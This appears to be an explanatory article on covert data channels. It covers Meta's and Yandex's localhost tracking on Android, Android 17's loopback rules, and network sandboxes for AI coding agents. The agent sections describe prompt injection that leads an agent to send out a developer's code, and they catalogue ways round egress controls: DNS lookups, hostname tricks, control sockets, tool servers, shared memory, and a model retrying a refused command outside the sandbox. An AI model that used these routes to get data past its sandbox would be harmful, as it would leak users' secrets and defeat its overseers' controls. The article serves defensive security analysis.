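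*Covert Web-to-App Tracking via Localhost on Android* (Girish, Acar and colleagues, 2025) also reports what happened when the affected sites were revisited without touching any cookie banner. On visits from Frankfurt, Meta's script still contacted loopback on 11,890 of 15,677 sites (75.8 percent), and Yandex's did so on 1,064 of 1,260 (84.4 percent). The shares for visits from New York were similar. A user who refused every cookie would therefore have had little protection, since most sites had already made the connection.

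To find out when the practice began, the researchers searched the HTTP Archive, which regularly records how popular sites behave. Yandex had used loopback since February 2017, more than eight years before the disclosure. Its software had features that made it hard to detect in automated app tests, which usually run for minutes or hours. Meta began in September 2024 and changed its technique several times in nine months. In May 2025, after the researchers had privately alerted Google, Chrome's engineers announced that they would disable the WebRTC feature Meta relied on. Within a few weeks, Meta's script was using a different part of WebRTC, although the researchers didn't find Meta's apps listening for the new version.

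The researchers found no such tracking on iPhones, but it was technically possible. In a test on iOS 18.5, a web page in Safari fetched data from another app over loopback. An iPhone normally suspends apps in the background, so a tracking app would need one of the exceptions that Apple grants for purposes such as playing audio. These limits on background activity made the path less useful, although they have little to do with network permissions.

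### The companies' responses

Journalists asked Meta and Yandex for comment the day before the disclosure, and both companies stopped the practice on 3 June, the day the disclosure was published. Meta said it had paused the feature while it talked with Google about a possible misunderstanding of Google's policies. Yandex denied that it de-anonymized users and said the feature only helped to personalize its apps. A Google representative said the companies had used browser features in ways that "blatantly violate our security and privacy principles".

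Yandex's denial depends on what counts as de-anonymizing. An advertising ID identifies a phone without naming its owner, but it lets a company connect the phone's web visits with its app use. Meta could connect visits to an account, which often carries a real name. The researchers found no sign that either company had told the public about the practice. Some web developers noticed unexplained loopback requests from Meta Pixel in September 2024 and asked about them on Meta's developer forum, but got no answer.

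Vlummens and colleagues argue that this silence settles the legal question in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires informed consent, which people can't give to something nobody has told them about. Users in several countries have since brought class actions.

### Port blocks and blocklists

Browser makers reacted faster than the makers of phone operating systems. Chrome 137 and Firefox blocked connections to the loopback ports that Meta and Yandex had used. Chrome 137 also changed WebRTC so that Meta's original technique no longer worked. DuckDuckGo and Brave had relied mostly on blocklists of known tracking companies, and DuckDuckGo added a few Yandex addresses that were missing from its list.

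| Browser | Open to the tracking before the fixes | First response | Local Network Access in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Meta and Yandex | port blocks and WebRTC change in version 137 | in the stable version |
| Firefox | Yandex | port blocks in version 139 | in the Nightly test version |
| DuckDuckGo | a few Yandex addresses | longer blocklist | not shipped |
| Brave | neither, because of its blocklist | already asked users about some loopback requests | not shipped |
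| Safari | no tracking found | none needed for these scripts | planned |

A port block stops only traffic to the listed ports, and Yandex could change its ports from a server without updating its apps. Blocklists similarly miss new tracking companies until they are added. Firewall vendors had the same problem after the leak tests. The fixes were still worth making because they protected users within weeks, while browser makers worked on a more general rule.

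### Local Network Access in browsers

Local Network Access is a proposed web standard that requires websites to get the user's permission before connecting to the user's own device or home network. It classifies addresses as public, local or loopback, in increasing order of privacy. A page needs permission to contact an address in a more private class than the one it came from. For example, a page from a public website needs permission to reach a home printer at a local address or an app listening on the loopback address 127.0.0.1. Browsers previously allowed these connections without permission, and web standards treated loopback as "potentially trustworthy", which exempted it from some restrictions on unencrypted connections.

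Chrome first shipped the standard in version 142, on 28 October 2025. The first design had a single permission covering local network and loopback connections, but the standard now has a separate permission for each. Chrome asks the user when a site first tries to connect, and allows the connection only if the user agrees. Chrome checks where a request actually goes, so a site can't avoid the prompt by using an ordinary-looking domain name that points to loopback.

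In January 2026, the standard covered ordinary web requests, but Chrome supported it for WebRTC only as an experiment that users had to switch on. The permission would therefore have stopped Yandex's requests unless the user agreed, but not the WebRTC connections Meta had been using. Chrome still depended on the port blocks and the change to WebRTC to stop those. Vlummens and colleagues also found side channels between web pages and apps that the new rules didn't cover. They saw no site using them, but reported them to the browser makers.

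Several kinds of site have legitimate reasons to contact loopback. Some apps send the user to the browser to log in, and the browser returns the result over loopback. Banks and shops use security scripts that check for remote-control software over loopback. Blocking all loopback connections would break these uses, and that is a good argument for asking the user instead.

But the question is hard for users to answer well, because the prompt can show which website is trying to connect but not which app will receive the data or what that app will do with it. Users and developers have also complained that the wording of Chrome's prompt is difficult to understand. The browser grants the permission to a whole site rather than to each script on it, so if a shop's login page and its advertising script both need loopback, the user has to allow both or neither.

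Local Network Access also doesn't apply when two apps connect without a browser. If the notes app sends data to a sync app over loopback, only the operating system can block the transfer.

### Android 17's loopback rules

Google changed its plans for loopback connections between apps while developing Android 17. Android Developers' *API Diff Specification* (2026), dated 26 February, shows that the second beta added the USE_LOOPBACK_INTERFACE permission. According to Android Developers' beta documentation, apps needed this permission to connect to each other, whether or not they were in the same profile, and both the sender and the receiver had to declare it in their manifests. An app could still connect to itself without it.

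The rule applied to apps that targeted Android 17, which were those whose developers had declared them ready for that version's rules. Older apps with the INTERNET permission would get the new permission automatically. If the notes app was older and the sync app targeted Android 17 without declaring the permission, Android would refuse the connection because the sync app, as the receiver, also needed the permission.

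Requiring the USE_LOOPBACK_INTERFACE permission would have stopped accidental contact between apps, but not the arrangement that prompted the requirement. The beta documentation listed it as an install-time permission, so Android would have granted it without asking the user. Meta could have declared it in the Facebook app. Browsers would have needed it too, because logins that return to an app over loopback would have failed without it. The main benefit would have been that researchers could see from an app's manifest that it requested loopback access to other apps.

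The rule is missing from the release documentation. Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, the later version of the page for apps that target Android 17, no longer includes it. The only loopback change in Google's table of all documented changes is a block on connections between profiles. According to Android Developers' *Verhaltensänderungen*, the German edition of the page on changes for all apps, this block applies regardless of the Android version an app targets and does not affect connections within a profile. Android Developers' *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* says the block is meant to protect company data, since many employees keep work and personal apps in separate profiles on one phone.

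| Loopback connection | Before Android 17 | Beta documentation | Release documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app to itself | needs INTERNET | needs INTERNET | needs INTERNET |
| An app to another app in the same profile | both need INTERNET | both must also declare USE_LOOPBACK_INTERFACE | no new requirement |
| An app to an app in another profile | both need INTERNET | both must also declare USE_LOOPBACK_INTERFACE | blocked by default |

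The USE_LOOPBACK_INTERFACE permission seems to remain in Android although the rule was dropped. The next edition of Android Developers' *API Diff Specification* (2026), dated 25 March, which covers changes between the second beta and the final API, doesn't list the permission as removed. Every Proxy's *Network permissions* page still says the permission lets the app communicate with a companion app on the phone, but this shows only what the app's developer expects, which may differ from what Android enforces. Google's release documentation describes no effect of the permission on apps in the same profile.

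Some permission does affect loopback connections between profiles. *Inter Profile Sharing*, Ventral Digital's page for an app that copies data between profiles over loopback, says that Android 17, released in June 2026, stopped this by default, but that users can restore it by connecting the phone to a computer and granting the app "the necessary permission". Bayton's *Android 17 enterprise features*, a guide for company administrators, says the block has no documented exceptions, so this one appears to be undocumented. Ventral Digital doesn't name the permission. The beta documentation described USE_LOOPBACK_INTERFACE as a permission that Android grants automatically at installation. The permission Ventral Digital mentions can't work that way, because the user wouldn't then need the computer.

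Android's source code suggests that system components have a separate override. The Android Open Source Project includes a system app that runs a local proxy server for other apps. It declares the FORCE_USE_LOOPBACK_INTERFACE permission and another for acting across users, and according to a comment, other apps couldn't use the proxy without them. Android 17 therefore still has permission checks on loopback, but the evidence doesn't establish that USE_LOOPBACK_INTERFACE controls any of them. Anyone who wants to keep an app's data from leaving should assume that an app with the INTERNET permission can still connect to any listening app in the same profile.

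### The local network permission is separate

Android 17 also introduced the ACCESS_LOCAL_NETWORK permission, which is separate from the loopback rules. It controls connections to other devices on the same local network, such as a television, a printer or a smart lamp. Before Android 17, any app with the INTERNET permission could contact these devices, and the list of devices in a home can help identify the user or reveal their location.

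According to Android Developers' *Local network permission*, apps that target Android 17 must ask the user for permission to access the local network, unless they let the user pick a device from a list the system displays. Older apps with the INTERNET permission receive local network permission automatically until their developers update them. The permission belongs to the same group as the Bluetooth permissions, so a user who has already allowed an app to use Bluetooth won't see another prompt.

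As cherepavel points out on GrapheneOS's forum, the permission has no effect on loopback. Refusing it also doesn't keep data in the house, because the app can still reach any server on the internet. stwy wanted the reverse for apps that control a television. Refusing the permission stops the notes app from sending notes to another device at home that might forward them, but the app can still send them directly over the internet.

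### Firewall rules or separate namespaces

Android 17 uses firewall rules to block loopback connections between profiles, according to a comment in *Nearby devices on by default to every app after Android 17 update*, a thread on GrapheneOS's forum. All the profiles still share one network namespace and therefore one loopback, and the rules are meant to detect and refuse connections between profiles. The commenter claims to have already found a way around them, and says GrapheneOS's developers might strengthen the block themselves.

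The claim comes without details, so it's weak evidence on its own. The commenter's argument for a different design is stronger because it doesn't depend on any particular flaw. A firewall rule works only if its author has anticipated every form of forbidden connection. If each profile had its own network namespace, 127.0.0.1 would refer to a different loopback interface in each one. An app in the work profile could then connect to every port on 127.0.0.1 without reaching an app in the personal profile, and Android wouldn't need a rule to block such connections.

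According to a reply in *Meta's covert web to app tracking via localhost*, a 2025 thread on the same forum, the change would require a major rewrite of Android's network handling, which GrapheneOS would then have to carry over to each new version. Android would have to connect every profile separately to the phone's Wi-Fi, mobile network and VPN, and keep those connections working as the user moves around. Some apps might also break. Ventral Digital's app, for example, would need a new way to copy files, and a permission could restore the old way only if Android built a bridge between the profiles.

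If Android gave each profile its own namespace, apps in the same profile would still share a loopback. Separating them would require a namespace for each app. That would stop the notes app from reaching a sync app over loopback, but it would also stop a browser from returning a login to the app that requested it. Android could offer a different channel for logins, preferably one that identifies the caller, as Binder does. App developers would have to adopt it before Google could remove loopback connections between apps.

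## Network sandboxes for AI coding agents

An AI coding agent edits files and runs shell commands. It can start almost any program on the machine, or write and run a new one, so nobody can list in advance every program it could use to send data out. Since 2025, companies that make these agents have sandboxed the commands, often using the same Linux and macOS mechanisms that restrict desktop apps.

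### Prompt injection and approval fatigue

The main reason to restrict a coding agent's network access is prompt injection. Someone can hide instructions in text the agent reads, such as web pages, bug reports and downloaded code, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, reproduces an example from OpenAI's documentation in which a bug report would lead the agent to send the developer's latest changes to an outside server.

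At first, the main safeguard was the user's approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could read files by default but asked for permission before most commands and changes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced Claude Code's sandbox that October, says that people who constantly click "approve" may stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem it calls "approval fatigue." In a sandbox, commands can run without a prompt because the operating system limits what they can reach. Anthropic reported 84 percent fewer permission prompts with the sandbox in its own use.

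That figure measures convenience, and Anthropic gave no details of how it counted. A user who sees fewer prompts also sees fewer of the agent's commands, so the change improves safety only if the sandbox stops what a careful user would have refused.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to limit both file and network access. Without a network limit, an agent that follows hidden instructions could send out private files, such as the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines. Without a file limit, the agent could change a file that another program will later run. For example, a shell runs a startup file whenever the developer opens a terminal, so an agent that can edit this file can add commands that will later run outside the sandbox.

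### From a shell command to the proxy

Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 describes how Claude Code's sandbox works. It is off until the user turns it on. After that, a command the agent runs normally goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code starts the command under bubblewrap on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS. Any program that the command starts is under the same limits.
2. The command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. It can read almost everything on the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user blocks them.
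3. On Linux, the command gets its own network namespace with no connection to the outside. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the egress proxy.
4. The proxy runs on the same machine, outside the sandbox. On Linux, a small relay program carries traffic to it through a Unix socket. Environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts, tell programs to use the proxy.
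5. The program gives the proxy the hostname it wants to reach. The proxy compares this with its lists of allowed and denied hosts.
6. The list of allowed hosts starts empty. If the host is on neither list, the command waits while Claude Code asks the user, who can allow the host for the session or permanently.

A program that ignores the proxy environment variables can't connect to anything, even an allowed host. This affects most database drivers and plain SSH, a tool for logging in to other machines. It is inconvenient, but it means a program can't gain network access by avoiding the proxy.

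Because commands can read so much by default, keeping secrets in depends mostly on the network limit. Users can add their own file limits, and Anthropic provides a setting that blocks commands from reading the home directory and other places where people keep files.

### A package installation and a refused request

Suppose a developer asks the agent to add a date-handling library to a JavaScript project. A tool called npm downloads such libraries as packages from a public registry.

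1. The agent runs npm's install command. In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, the command starts without a prompt.
2. npm asks the proxy for a connection to registry.npmjs.org. The host isn't on the allowlist yet, so Claude Code asks the user, who allows it for the session.
3. The proxy looks up the registry's address, checks that it isn't an address on the user's own machine, and connects.
4. npm sets up an encrypted connection to the registry through the proxy. The proxy passes the data along without being able to read it.
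5. npm saves the package in the project folder. If the package includes an installation script, the script runs in the sandbox too.

Suppose the script collects settings from the machine and tries to upload them to stats.example. A direct connection fails because the sandbox has no route out. If the script uses the proxy, the user sees a prompt about an unfamiliar host and denies access. An administrator or user can also set a strict allowlist, so that the proxy blocks unlisted hosts without prompting.

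When the sandbox refuses a connection, Claude Code includes the host's name in the command's result, which the model reads. The model may then retry the command outside the sandbox. In manual permission mode, the user gets a prompt that marks the command as unsandboxed. But if the user already has a rule allowing the command, that rule also approves the retry, and any upload it makes goes through without a prompt. Anthropic offers a setting that disables these retries for users who want the refusal to be final.

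The permission mode also determines how new hosts are approved. In auto mode, the model lists the hosts a command needs, and a second model reviews the list together with the command. Only that command can reach the approved hosts, and only while it runs. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the proxy lets commands reach any host that isn't explicitly denied, unless the strict allowlist or a similar restriction is on. Network access can therefore differ widely between developers who all have the sandbox on.

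### Codex and Docker Sandboxes

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also restricts commands and the programs they start. Docker, which makes container software, instead runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine. The table compares both with Claude Code, using documentation from 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default network state | no limit until the user turns on the sandbox, then no hosts without approval | off for commands | the user chooses a preset; the "Balanced" one allows common development sites |
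| Unit of isolation | a shell command and the programs it starts | a command and the programs it starts | a virtual machine that contains the agent |
| Who holds credentials | commands can read them unless the user blocks or masks them | the proxy can add them to matching requests | a proxy on the host adds most of them |
| Loopback and private addresses | refuses names that lead only to the user's own machine; allows listed names on a private network | refuses names that lead to either, even if listed, unless the user changes a setting | loopback leads to the virtual machine itself; a rule can open a service on the host |
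| What rules can match | hosts and ports | hosts; also methods and paths when the proxy adds a credential | hosts and ports; also methods, paths and query parameters for web requests |

A web request's method is its type, such as GET to fetch data or POST to submit it. The path is the part of a web address after the hostname, and query parameters are values added after the path.

Codex starts with the network off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, but turning it on can allow more access than a user expects. Host rules apply only after the user also turns on a separate proxy feature. The older network setting by itself lets commands reach every host, as Vaughan (2026) points out in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*. OpenAI restricts its own copies of Codex by allowing expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones, according to the company's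 *Running Codex safely*.

Docker's defaults have become stricter. In March 2026, when the feature was experimental, Docker's *Network policies* described a default that allowed everything except private, loopback and similar addresses. By November, Docker's *Local policy* described three presets: "Open", "Balanced" and "Locked Down". Under the last two, Docker blocks a request that matches no rule and asks the user about it. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* recommends that its developers start with Balanced and widen it for each project. However, if a developer moves a sandbox to Docker's cloud service, Docker does not transfer the rules the developer added locally.

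A virtual machine has fewer indirect paths than a restricted command, but Docker still provides several for convenience. By default, the agent shares the current project folder with the host. It can change files there that later run automatically on the host, outside the virtual machine, for instance when the developer commits changes. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes an alternative in which the agent works on a private copy and the developer decides what to bring back. The agent can still read the original folder, including any password files the developer left there. Programs in the sandbox can also write text to the host's clipboard.

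In all three products, some of an agent's tools run outside the sandbox used for its commands, so a network limit on commands may not cover those tools.

### Loopback from the proxy's side

An egress proxy can expose the host's loopback services to a sandboxed command. On Linux, a sandboxed command that connects to 127.0.0.1 reaches only its own network namespace. But the proxy runs on the host, where 127.0.0.1 leads to the developer's databases, test servers and debugging tools. If the proxy connects to whatever address an allowed hostname resolves to, whoever controls that hostname can direct the proxy to one of these services. The proxy would then be a confused deputy, a program tricked into using access that the requester lacks.

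Claude Code's proxy worked this way until version 2.1.284. It now looks up each allowed name and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses. Codex has a similar check, according to *network proxy*, the README for OpenAI's proxy. Docker's March 2026 version checked addresses too, but skipped the check for hosts that the user had explicitly allowed, because this was faster.

Developers often want the agent to reach a local server, for example to test a website it has just changed. On macOS, Claude Code has a setting that allows this, but it opens every loopback port, and Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command could then use a service without a password to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's configuration for its own staff also lets Codex use loopback. Docker Workshop's *Network policy*, a community tutorial, shows a narrower Docker rule that opens a single port on the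 host, so the agent can reach a test server but not a database on another port.

### What a hostname check misses

Web browsers and npm encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt this traffic, so it can detect that a command connected to github.com, but not whether the command downloaded a library or uploaded the developer's private files.

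Many hosts that developers need also accept uploads. Anthropic and Docker both give the example of github.com, where anyone can create an account and publish files, so a rule for the whole host covers every account. Docker also warns that its default list includes broad entries, such as all of Google's APIs, which cover many services besides AI. *Local policy*, in Docker's August 2026 edition, says that the Balanced preset also allows every address at Azure Blob Storage, where Microsoft's customers store files of any kind. An agent with that access may be able to upload data to a stranger's storage.

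A proxy that checks only the hostname can let through requests to sites it is meant to block. A large provider may serve thousands of sites from the same machines, so a program may be able to name one site to the proxy and then request another inside the encrypted connection. Anthropic and Docker both document this limit. Vercel, a web hosting company that also runs sandboxes, tells its users that a domain allowlist controls which hostname a connection negotiates but not which site receives the request.

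User approval doesn't solve these problems. The prompt shows which host a command would connect to but not what data it would send, and nearly every developer will allow github.com.

### Name lookups

A DNS lookup can carry data because the program chooses the text of the hostname, and a DNS resolver may pass it on to a server run by the domain's owner. A name can have about 250 characters, so a 2,000-character note would fit in fewer than twenty lookups. This is much faster than most of the covert channels in the Orange Book, and it works even if every later connection fails.

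Claude Code avoids most of this problem because its proxy checks each hostname a sandboxed command sends before any DNS lookup, and only allowed names reach the DNS. The command has no other way to look up a name on the internet.

Docker Sandboxes used to check web requests but not DNS lookups, so a program could use lookups to get data past the allowlist. Lutra Security's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026), a copy of Docker's vulnerability record from June, credits Sophie Lemos with finding the flaw and rates its severity at 5.7 out of 10. It lists versions from 0.13.0 up to, but not including, 0.33.0 as affected. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, the sandbox's DNS resolver now enforces the same policy as the proxy that checks web requests.

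In May 2026, shortly before the record appeared, an earlier edition of *Default security posture* described DNS traffic as blocked at the network layer. That may well have been true of packets the sandbox tried to send directly, but it could still send DNS lookups to Docker's resolver, which forwarded them through the host. This is the same mistake as blocking an app's socket while still letting it use the browser.

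Other providers leave some of the choice to their customers. E2B, which hosts sandboxes for AI-written code, acknowledges in *Internet access* that allowing a public DNS resolver leaves a gap. It suggests that customers run their own resolver, or allow none and enter the names they need by hand. Vercel's strictest setting blocks all network traffic, including DNS lookups.

A DNS resolver that a customer runs stops data from leaving through DNS lookups only if it refuses unapproved names. If it looks up every name it receives, the data still leaves through a different server.

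### Encrypted Client Hello

Some sandboxes find the hostname by reading the traffic instead of requiring programs to give it to a proxy. A TLS connection begins with a message called the Client Hello, which normally includes the hostname in readable form because a server that hosts many sites needs it to select the right one. According to Sail Research's *Sailboxes network policy*, its filter allows a connection to a listed hostname only if the connection's first bytes contain that name. E2B also reads the name but then connects to that host itself, which is safer than using an address chosen by the program.

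Programs have to contact an explicit proxy directly, so it misses traffic from web tools that ignore proxy settings. A filter that reads the name from traffic covers those tools too, but only if it can read the name.

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), an extension to TLS, hides the hostname a program sends when it opens a connection. The site's operator publishes an encryption key, usually through the DNS, and the program uses that key to encrypt the real hostname. Only a general name stays readable, typically one belonging to the company hosting the site.

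Suppose the allowlist contains notes.example but not files.example, and both sites use ECH through the same hosting company, host.example. The filter sees host.example in both cases, so it can't enforce the developer's rule. If it blocks that name, the agent can't reach notes.example. If it allows the name, the agent can also reach files.example and any other site behind host.example.

A sandbox can stop its DNS resolver from returning Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) keys, so that ordinary programs will send the hostname unencrypted. This protects against accidental connections, but not against a program that already has the key.

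With an explicit proxy, the program must send the hostname in a separate request before TLS begins. The proxy needs that name to open the connection, so ECH doesn't hide it. Claude Code's check therefore still works, and so does Docker's when a program is set up to use its explicit proxy. Docker routes other programs' connections through a transparent proxy, which works without any setup in the program.

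ECH removes one check from an explicit proxy, which could otherwise compare the hostname the program requested with the one in the Client Hello and refuse the connection if they differed. With ECH, the proxy would have to decrypt the connection to find out which site the program is really contacting.

### Control sockets

The Docker engine, the background service that runs containers, has far more power over a computer than an ordinary program. Developers' tools control it through a socket file, and any program that can use this socket can tell the engine to start a container with access to the host's files and network. Anthropic warns that allowing a sandboxed command to use the socket effectively gives that command access to the host.

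On Linux, Claude Code blocks Unix sockets with an optional seccomp filter. Without the filter, a command may still reach host services, such as the download service in the earlier example, through their socket files. On Windows, where Claude Code's sandbox runs inside a Linux environment called WSL2, the filter also stops commands from starting Windows programs outside the sandbox. A developer who has installed the required packages may reasonably think the sandbox is complete, so requiring the filter too would be safer.

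Ordinary Docker commands don't work in Claude Code's sandbox. Developers can exclude them from the sandbox, but they then run with the developer's full access. If the agent can edit the file that defines what Docker runs, it can affect what happens outside the sandbox. Docker Sandboxes handle this better by giving each virtual machine its own Docker engine, so the agent can build and run containers without access to the host's engine.

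### Decrypting proxies

A proxy that decrypts TLS can check the actual request, so it can detect a request for a different site and distinguish a download from an upload. The sandbox has to trust a certificate made for the proxy, which lets the proxy pose as the destination server. The proxy decrypts each request, applies the rules, and encrypts it again for the real server.

Docker says on its website that its proxy does this by default, both to check policy and to add credentials. NVIDIA documents a sandbox whose rules also depend on which program is making the request. The package manager could then be allowed to contact the registry while a script the agent has just written is blocked. For some types of service, the NVIDIA sandbox's proxy also decrypts the connection and checks the method and path.

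Some programs accept only a particular certificate and won't connect through a proxy that decrypts traffic. Docker's older documentation describes a bypass for these programs, which passes their traffic through without decrypting it. The proxy also handles the passwords and private documents in the traffic it decrypts, so a flaw in it could expose more than a flaw in an ordinary proxy.

Decrypting traffic does not by itself stop data from leaving. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic so that the proxy can add credentials, but Anthropic says the setting does not filter content. Even a filter that inspects all traffic can still miss private data, because an agent can summarise, translate or encode the data before sending it.

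### Internal mirrors

For many projects, the agent needs the network mainly to download packages. An organisation can keep copies of approved packages on its own server, called a mirror, and allow the agent to contact only that server. Docker lets organisations route downloads of container images (the files containers start from) through their own mirror.

If an organisation's package mirror already has every package the agent may request and accepts no uploads, the agent's package requests never leave the organisation. But many mirrors fetch missing packages from the public registry on request. The agent chooses the package name, so the request can carry a little data out, as a name lookup can. To prevent this, the mirror has to refuse unknown packages until a person adds them, so developers have to wait for new packages.

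Another way is to install packages before the agent starts. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Securing Codex CLI* that Codex setup scripts keep their internet access so that they can install what a project needs, and that the agent starts work afterwards. During setup, the agent hasn't yet read any hidden instructions, but the packages' own scripts run with network access, so a malicious package is a greater risk than it would be inside the sandbox. Installing packages in advance also doesn't help if the agent later needs another library.

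### Credentials added outside the sandbox

Agents often need passwords or access tokens, for example to download from a private registry or publish changes on GitHub. A developer can avoid giving these to the agent by having the proxy add them to requests. In Docker Sandboxes, according to Docker's *Credentials*, the agent sees only a placeholder, and the proxy adds the real credential from the host machine to the request before forwarding it. Claude Code can do something similar, and lets the user limit which hosts receive each credential.

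If an agent follows hidden instructions and sends its token to a stranger, the stranger gets a useless placeholder. This protects short secrets much better than filtering does, because a real token could leave through almost any path, even a slow one. By replacing the credential in a request, the proxy can also prevent the agent from using someone else's account to upload data to a permitted service, as long as the service reads the credential only from the part of the request that the proxy replaces.

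The agent can still use the credential for whatever the proxy allows. If a token can publish to every repository a developer owns, the agent can publish private files to a public one through the proxy. By default, Docker also forwards requests to the developer's SSH agent, a program that signs logins with the developer's keys. The keys stay on the host, but any program in the sandbox can request a signature. Some credentials do enter the sandbox. According to Arrange Act Assert, a developer's site, Docker writes passwords for container registries into a file that the agent can read.

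### Rules for repositories and requests

Claude Code on the web, which runs the agent on Anthropic's servers, limits what the agent can do with a credential. It uses a proxy for git, the tool developers use to record and publish versions of their code. According to Anthropic, git inside the sandbox has a credential that works only with this proxy. When the agent publishes a change, the proxy adds the real GitHub token only after checking the request, including whether it goes to the branch the user configured.

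Letting the agent push only to a permitted branch is much stricter than allowing github.com, because the agent can't publish to a stranger's repository through the proxy. The remaining risk depends on who can read that branch. If the agent adds private data by mistake, only colleagues can read it in a private repository, but anyone can in a public one.

Docker's rules for methods and paths offer similar control over other services. OpenAI's proxy can also use methods and paths to determine whether to add a credential. The example in its *network proxy* file adds a GitHub token only to certain requests under OpenAI's own repositories. The version described in that file can't match request bodies, where most uploads carry their data.

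A program limited to GET requests can still send data out, because it chooses the text of the path and query parameters, as the notes app did with the web address it gave the browser. A rule that allows any path under a host leaves plenty of room for data. The proxy can remove most of that room by allowing only one exact path with no query parameters, but it would also have to control the request's headers, which are additional lines of text sent with the request.

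For a project whose packages are already fixed, a developer could allow requests only to the exact address of each one. This comes close to Lampson's masking, in which the caller determines the whole message, not only its destination. An exact list suits automated builds, which download the same files each time. An agent investigating an unfamiliar error has to open pages that nobody could have listed in advance, so the developer has to allow broader requests or approve them one by one.

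## Tools and other agents as routes to the network

A command sandbox limits the shell commands an agent runs and any programs they start, but not the agent's other tools. A coding agent whose commands have no network access may still be able to search the web, call a tool server or hand a task to a second agent, and each of these can send the agent's text over the network.

When the agent's commands start other programs, those programs inherit the sandbox. But a tool server or a second agent uses its own network access, under rules that somebody else may have set.

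| Route | Who opens the outside connection | Whose rules apply | Does the agent's restriction carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server | the tool server | those of whoever runs the server | only if the sandbox contains the server too |
| Search or fetch tool run by the model's provider | the provider's servers | the provider's, with any settings it offers customers | no |
| Another agent | that agent or its tools | those set for that agent | only if somebody gives it the same limits |
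| Shared store | whichever program reads the data later | those set for the reader | no |
| Output for the user | the user's browser or chat app, or the user | the app's settings and the user's judgement | no |
| The model itself | the program that runs the agent | the contract with the provider | no, because the agent can't work without this connection |

### Tool servers outside the firewall

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, has a firewall that is on by default. According to GitHub, the firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. It doesn't apply to MCP servers, setup steps that a repository's owners configure, or anything outside the GitHub Actions environment where the agent works. GitHub tells customers not to treat the firewall as a comprehensive security solution.

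Suppose an administrator connects Copilot to a tool server for the company's issue tracker. If the tracker isn't on the allowlist, the firewall blocks shell commands that try to contact it. But the agent can still reach the tracker through the tool server, whose traffic doesn't go through the firewall. GitHub warns that Copilot uses a configured server's tools without asking for approval, so the administrator has to decide in advance whether those tools are safe.

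How much data can leave through a tool call depends on what the agent can write in it. A tool that fetches an issue by its number accepts only a few digits, but one that posts a comment can carry a whole file. The administrator could put the tool server inside the sandbox, but the server would then lose its network access too, and most tool servers exist to reach something the agent can't.

### Search tools, shared stores and the user's screen

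Model providers often run search and fetch tools on their own servers. The agent writes a query or a web address and the provider sends it on, so the request never passes through the sandbox's egress proxy. A fetch tool is riskier than a search tool because the website's owner receives the full address, whereas a search query goes to a search company whose records an outsider usually can't read. The provider can reduce this risk by fetching only addresses that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier search results.

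Data can also leave through shared storage, though more slowly. A coding agent without network access may save a file in a repository, and an automated build with network access may read it an hour later. Some agents also keep a memory, a set of notes for later sessions. If one session handles private data offline and writes it to memory, a later session with web access can read it. Data can also pass this way through message boards that agents use to coordinate. In each case, the program or session that reads the data opens the network connection, and it may have no way to detect that the data was written by one that was offline.

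An agent's answer can also cause a web request. If a chat app displays images from the addresses in an answer, the user's device contacts whatever server the agent named. The app can prevent this by loading images only from approved hosts. It can do little to stop a user from copying the answer into an email, perhaps without noticing the private data in it.

Copilot's firewall could leak data in an unusual way, through its own warnings. When it blocks a request, GitHub posts a warning on the pull request, the page where people review the agent's changes. The warning includes the blocked address and the command, which reviewers need. But an address can contain private data, and on a public repository anyone could read it there unless GitHub removed it. Denning had warned that a program can send information through the record of its own violations.

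An agent's connection to its model carries more data than its tools or other agents do. Everything the agent reads becomes part of the model's input, so if the model runs on a provider's servers, the data leaves the machine before the agent calls any tools. Companies accept this because they trust the provider and have a contract covering how it stores and uses the data. The only way to remove the connection to the provider is to run the model on the organisation's own machines.

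### What MCP passes along a call

When an agent calls a tool server, the server must decide what the agent may do. The latest version of MCP, released on 28 July 2026, bases this decision on access tokens, strings that prove a right to use a particular service. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers download MCP's software development kits more than 400 million times a month, so its rules affect many tools.

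Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) sets out the rules. For the issue tracker, they work like this:

1. The agent's program sends the tool server a token issued for that server.
2. The server checks that the token was meant for it, and must reject any other.
3. To contact the tracker, the server uses a separate token, issued for the tracker. It must not forward the one it received.

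These rules prevent a token for one service from working at another. They also mean that the request reaches the tracker with only the tool server's authority, and nothing in the exchange indicates that it began with an agent that is not allowed to use the network.

MCP addresses confused deputies more directly in one case, where a tool server connects many client programs to an outside service under a single identity. The server must get the user's consent for each newly registered client before forwarding it to that service. This prevents an unknown client from using consent the user gave to another, but it doesn't require the server to check what a permitted client sends.

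Many servers don't follow the token rules at all. In the previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), authorization was optional, and servers that ran as local programs were supposed to take their credentials from the environment. In *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, peteski22 (2025) complains that an earlier version gave developers no standard way to authenticate to the outside service, and describes official servers that use a single fixed token of their own. Every caller of such a server acts with the same authority. Hardy's compiler had the same problem, because its licence worked for any user who named a file.

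### Pausing for authorization in Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for requests between agents, which may belong to different companies. An early A2A guide describes agents as "opaque", meaning they don't share their memory or tools. The agent that receives a request decides what the caller may do and how to carry out the task. A coding agent that asks another agent to explain an error message therefore may not know whether that agent will answer from memory or paste the message into a search engine.

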